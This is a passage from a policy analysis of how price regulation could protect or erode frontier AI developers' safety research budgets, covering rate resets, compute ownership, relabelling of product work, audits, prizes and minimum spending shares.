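| 1 | $0.50 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.50 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 3 | $1.50 billion | $1.63 billion | $1.75 billion | $2.0 billion |
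| 4 | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $2.0 billion |

An early reset helps only if the regulator accepts safety costs fairly reliably. A regulator that resets prices after one year and has a 50% chance of refusing the cost gives the developer more reason to cut safety spending than one that waits two years and always accepts the cost.

The risk of refusal also weakens a balancing account. If the regulator reviews the spending every year and has a 25% chance of refusing the $500 million each time, the developer expects to lose $125 million a year by doing the research. Cutting the research would save shareholders an expected $500 million over four years, even though they could not keep any unspent money.

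A developer could also time its cuts around the regulator's reviews. Suppose the regulator bases prices for the third and fourth years on what the developer spent in the second. The developer cuts research in the first and third years and restores it in the second and fourth. It keeps $1 billion, as much as it would from a continuous cut, and goes into the next review with its allowance intact. Research loses only half as much money as under a continuous cut, but a team that shrinks and grows every year would struggle to finish a long project. The regulator could discourage this by basing prices on average spending over several years.

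### Staff, rented computers and owned computers

So far in this example, safety research has been an operating cost. Suppose instead that the developer can do the same $500 million of work each year by hiring more staff, renting computers, or using $1.5 billion of its own computers. The last option costs customers $300 million in depreciation, $150 million in permitted return and $50 million in electricity and upkeep.

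Staff and rented computers earn shareholders nothing extra. Their gain from owned computers depends on the return they could get elsewhere:

| Return investors require | Yearly gain from staff or rented computers | Yearly gain from owned computers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0 | 2% × $1.5 billion = $30 million |
| 10% | $0 | $0 |
| 15% | $0 | −5% × $1.5 billion = −$75 million |

If investors require 8%, the developer has a reason to prefer its own machines, as the evidence on US electric utilities would suggest. But $30 million a year is small compared with the $500 million it could save before a reset by not doing the work. For a safety budget, the reset date and the risk of refusal probably matter more than the bias towards capital.

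Owned computers create a different problem, because a developer can easily move them to other work. If product teams take over the $1.5 billion of machines from safety researchers, the depreciation continues and the accounts look almost the same. A balancing account that tracked only dollars could miss the change. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A regulator would therefore have to track the computing hours each kind of work uses, as well as the developer's spending.

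The invented company also owns far more of its equipment than some real developers do. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Whether to own or rent can be mainly a financing decision. According to the trade publication Forkast, special-purpose companies buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, an arrangement that keeps $71 billion of debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

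Under cost-of-service regulation, this choice would greatly affect the share of profit a developer loses when the regulator disallows spending. With $100 billion of assets, the invented company's permitted profit is $10 billion, and a $500 million disallowance takes 5% of it. If the company rented nearly everything and owned only $5 billion of assets, its permitted profit would be $500 million, and the same disallowance would take all of it. Unless the regulator let some leases into the rate base or calculated profit in another way, developers that rent would have very little to spend on research it refused to approve.

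### Where AI developers differ from utilities

AI equipment may lose its commercial value much sooner than power lines, which can last for decades. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If the invented company's computers lasted half as long as it expected, yearly depreciation would double to $40 billion and the company would need $80 billion from customers. A regulator facing a price rise of one-third would look hard for costs to refuse, so the rapid ageing of equipment makes safety research less secure.

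The bias towards capital is weaker for assets that age quickly. Suppose the permitted return is two percentage points above what investors require. A dollar spent on a power line that lasts 40 years earns shareholders about 41 cents extra over its life, while a dollar spent on a computer that lasts five years earns them 6 cents. A developer would therefore have less reason than an electric utility to replace researchers with machines.

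AI developers also grow much faster than utilities. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. If the invented company's total spending grew fourfold a year, a safety allowance fixed at $2 billion would fall to one-sixteenth of its original share of spending after two years. A fixed allowance would therefore erode safety research relative to the company's other spending, unless the regulator linked it to the company's size.

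Foreign rivals and downloadable models outside the price control would make cost-of-service regulation less protective. If they forced the developer to cut its prices by 5%, it would lose $3 billion a year, more than its whole safety budget. Its prices would then be below the permitted level, so the reset would not affect them, and shareholders could keep the savings from cutting safety research for all four years. That would raise their gain from $1 billion to $2 billion. Competition would also weaken a levy, as it did for US gas research.

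*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slower US progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer useful secrets to steal. A rule that made every US developer move computing power into safety research might therefore shrink their lead less than it first appears. But this effect would not help against a rival that sold an existing model more cheaply.

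Investors who expect high growth create another difficulty. Suppose the company wants $50 billion of new computers and investors require a 15% return. A permitted return of 10% would leave them $2.5 billion a year short on the new computers alone, giving managers a strong reason to look for savings, including in safety research. If the regulator raised the permitted return to 15%, customers would pay $5 billion a year more on the existing assets and get no extra research. Either choice would put the safety budget under more pressure than it would face at a slow-growing utility.

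A utility with a fixed territory can usually count on its customers to cover its long-term costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has committed to huge computing bills while its customers can leave at any time. If a tenth of the invented company's customers left, its revenue would fall by $6 billion. If its costs fell by only $2 billion, the $4 billion gap would be twice its safety budget. The regulator could let it raise prices by about 7% to fill the gap, but this might drive away more customers.

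Foreign sales also limit how much one regulator can take back. Suppose half of the company's sales are abroad, where no regulator controls its prices. After a reset, the home regulator would lower domestic customers' bills by $250 million a year, and shareholders would keep the other $250 million. Their four-year gain from cutting research would rise from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The home regulator might also refuse to make domestic customers pay for more than half of the research.

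Finally, an AI regulator would probably know even less about the company's work than a utility regulator knows about a utility's. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators and officials who deal with frontier AI lack time and technical competence, and that the public will have to rely on developers for information for the foreseeable future. A regulator that could not tell good research from bad might reject useful work, which would increase the reward for cutting it, or approve almost anything, which would protect the reported budget but not necessarily the research.

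Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if the law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A price regulator could create the same incentive by using a company's own findings against it in a rate case.

### Relabelling product work as safety research

The five rules assume that everyone agrees on what counts as safety research. Suppose the developer has a balancing account for safety and fixed prices for everything else. It stops $500 million a year of research on whether its models deceive people, and moves the same amount of work on a more reliable coding assistant into the safety account. The account still shows $2 billion of spending, so customers get no refund. The developer no longer pays for the coding work out of its other income, and over four years shareholders keep $2 billion, as much as they would with no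 price control.

A developer could do this without lying. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two. The coding assistant might become safer as it became more reliable. But customers would have paid for the reliability work anyway, and the more exploratory research would have stopped.

The classification problem matters even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, a regulator must set the shares of computing power for safety, capability research and customers before it knows how safety research works. In one of the main cases, the probability of catastrophe is at worst 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be if a fully informed regulator made the best choice. The regulator could eliminate that gap by learning whether safety work also advances capability, but learning whether safety research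 was unusually unproductive would not reduce it. The model's risks are assumed, but the result suggests that a regulator should not treat classification as a minor accounting problem.

Any definition of safety spending would soon have to settle whether monitoring counts. OpenAI's system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin reported. If the invented company used a similar system on $10 billion of computing, the monitoring would cost $2 billion, as much as its entire safety research programme. If monitoring counted, the company could report $4 billion of safety spending, or abolish the research and still report $2 billion. Both activities may be worth paying for, but a regulator that wanted to protect research would have to count them separately.

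### Definitions and audits

A written definition would rule out the most obvious relabelling. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample legal wording would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which it defines as work intended to create models able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They wrote it to decide which companies to regulate, so it does not separate safety research from other research. A regulator could use similar wording to define the total research and development spending against which it measures a safety budget.

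Even that total is hard to measure. When Ball and Ramakrishnan consider limits based on the computing power used to train a model, they ask whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours counting all the costs and computing power that go into a project before the final system. A safety definition would have to apply the same counting rules to safety and capability research. If a developer counted failed experiments in its safety budget but left them out of its capability budget, its safety share would look larger than it was.

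Outside auditors could check how a company applied the definition, but AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would be easier to audit. Developers would have to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. They could also donate the computing power to non-profit safety groups. Auditors would mainly check that developers had published their work. A developer that used this computing power to improve its products would pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors.

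Requiring publication would make relabelling much less attractive, but it could make the research less useful. Developers would not want to use their most advanced code in experiments they had to publish, and some results could help people misuse a model. The proposal would let researchers ask auditors to withhold certain details. The minimum would start at about 5% of computing power, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and would rise to perhaps 25% if the system worked.

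A minimum as low as 5% would be hard to enforce by classifying computing power, because even the stronger audits Dean and Larsen propose could misclassify more than 5% of it. AI Futures Project's alternative would keep the research private but have auditors estimate how much it improved the company's models, then raise or lower the minimum accordingly. That would preserve more secrets, but auditors would again have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

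### Paying for results

A government could avoid the accounting problem by paying for research results. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a government offers $1 billion for a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. A developer that thinks a $150 million project has a 20% chance of winning expects to gain $50 million by trying. It gains nothing by calling other work safety research, because the prize depends on the result.

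The prize would work best for problems with a clear test of success. The most important problems may not have one because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule it out. A developer could win the prize with a method that detected deception in today's models but failed on the next generation.

Payment for results would also do little for research that reduces risk by showing that a promising idea doesn't work. If ten teams each spend $150 million and one wins, the other nine lose their money, even if their failures help the winner. A company with investors to satisfy might prefer a smaller but safer payment for doing the work. Prizes could add to a protected research budget but would be a poor replacement for one.

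### A minimum share of research spending

The best-known proposal for a spending minimum also comes from Bengio and colleagues. In *Science* in May 2024, they called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to AI safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities. They did not propose a penalty for companies that spent less.

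The definition of safety research was broad. It included overseeing models, understanding their internal workings, testing them for dangerous abilities, making them behave predictably in new situations, reducing bias and building defences against misuse. A developer would want to do some of this work for commercial reasons, which would make the target easier to reach but less effective at protecting research that nobody would otherwise fund.

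Suppose the invented company spends $24 billion a year on AI research and development, including its $2 billion for safety. Its safety share is about 8%. It could reach one-third in several ways:

| How the company complies | Capability research | Safety research | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money from capability research | $16 billion | $8 billion | $0 |
| Keeps capability research unchanged | $22 billion | $11 billion | $9 billion |
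| Relabels $6 billion of existing work | $22 billion in practice, $16 billion on paper | $2 billion in practice, $8 billion on paper | $0 |

Keeping capability research unchanged would use up nearly all of the company's permitted profit unless customers paid the extra cost. Moving money would cost nothing at first but could delay better products. Relabelling would avoid both problems, so a minimum share would make it more tempting unless auditors could catch it. If evading the rule saved the company $2 billion and the chance of getting caught were one in five, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make evasion unprofitable.

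Outsiders cannot easily check how far real developers are from one-third. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides AI companies' spending into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, but it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6% of its research computing relies on best-effort labels. If the one-third rule applied to computing alone, that share would have to rise more than fivefold. The gap might be smaller if the company counted salaries and everything on Bengio and colleagues' list.

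Vipra and Korinek suggested a related rule in September 2023, under which frontier developers would have to invest in safety research in proportion to the dangers of their models, much as banks must hold more capital when they take more risk. This would direct more safety funding to the most dangerous work than a flat share of research spending would. But regulators have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the thousands of past loans they can use to estimate a bank's likely losses.

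Later proposals have moved away from a fixed one-third. AI Futures Project's example would eventually reserve 70% of a developer's computing power for outside customers, 25% for published safety research, and 5% for capability research. Safety research would then get five-sixths of all research computing. The rule's main purpose is to slow AI development, so it would restrict capability research as well as protect safety research.

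Gan, who cites the one-third proposal, favours doing most of the extra safety work early. The plan that lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51% in the baseline starts by giving safety more than a third of all computing power, then reduces the share. A constant share of about 15% costs customers the same but lowers the probability only to 58%. Early safety research helps more because its findings protect against all later risks.

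AI Futures Project has a different worry, that constant shares would slow development mostly while AI systems were still fairly weak. It thinks extra time would be more useful later, when systems are more dangerous and more capable AI researchers can help study them. The disagreement depends partly on how much AI improves safety research. In Gan's model, the case for doing more safety research early could reverse only if that research became more than about three times as productive during the period. That seems possible if AI systems take over much of the work, so a regulator should be wary of fixing a declining share years in advance.

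Gan also finds that extra safety computing should sometimes come from capability research rather than customers. In the baseline case, customers lose less this way when capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, but the threshold also depends on how they value the service they lose. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work. Gan's model measures lost service rather than money, so it cannot show how a minimum share would affect prices or profits.

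*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes that the government wait until automated AI research passes a risk threshold, then encourage companies to move resources into safer uses. These could include safety research, but also serving more customers and developing new applications. A developer under financial pressure would probably choose the uses that brought in money, so this approach would not protect a safety budget unless the rules reserved part of the resources for safety research.

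Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no minimum for safety research, and Gan points out that it doesn't specify an amount of computing power for that research either. A developer could therefore use the accord in a rate case to justify the cost of monitoring and audits, but would find it harder to argue that the accord required a particular research budget.
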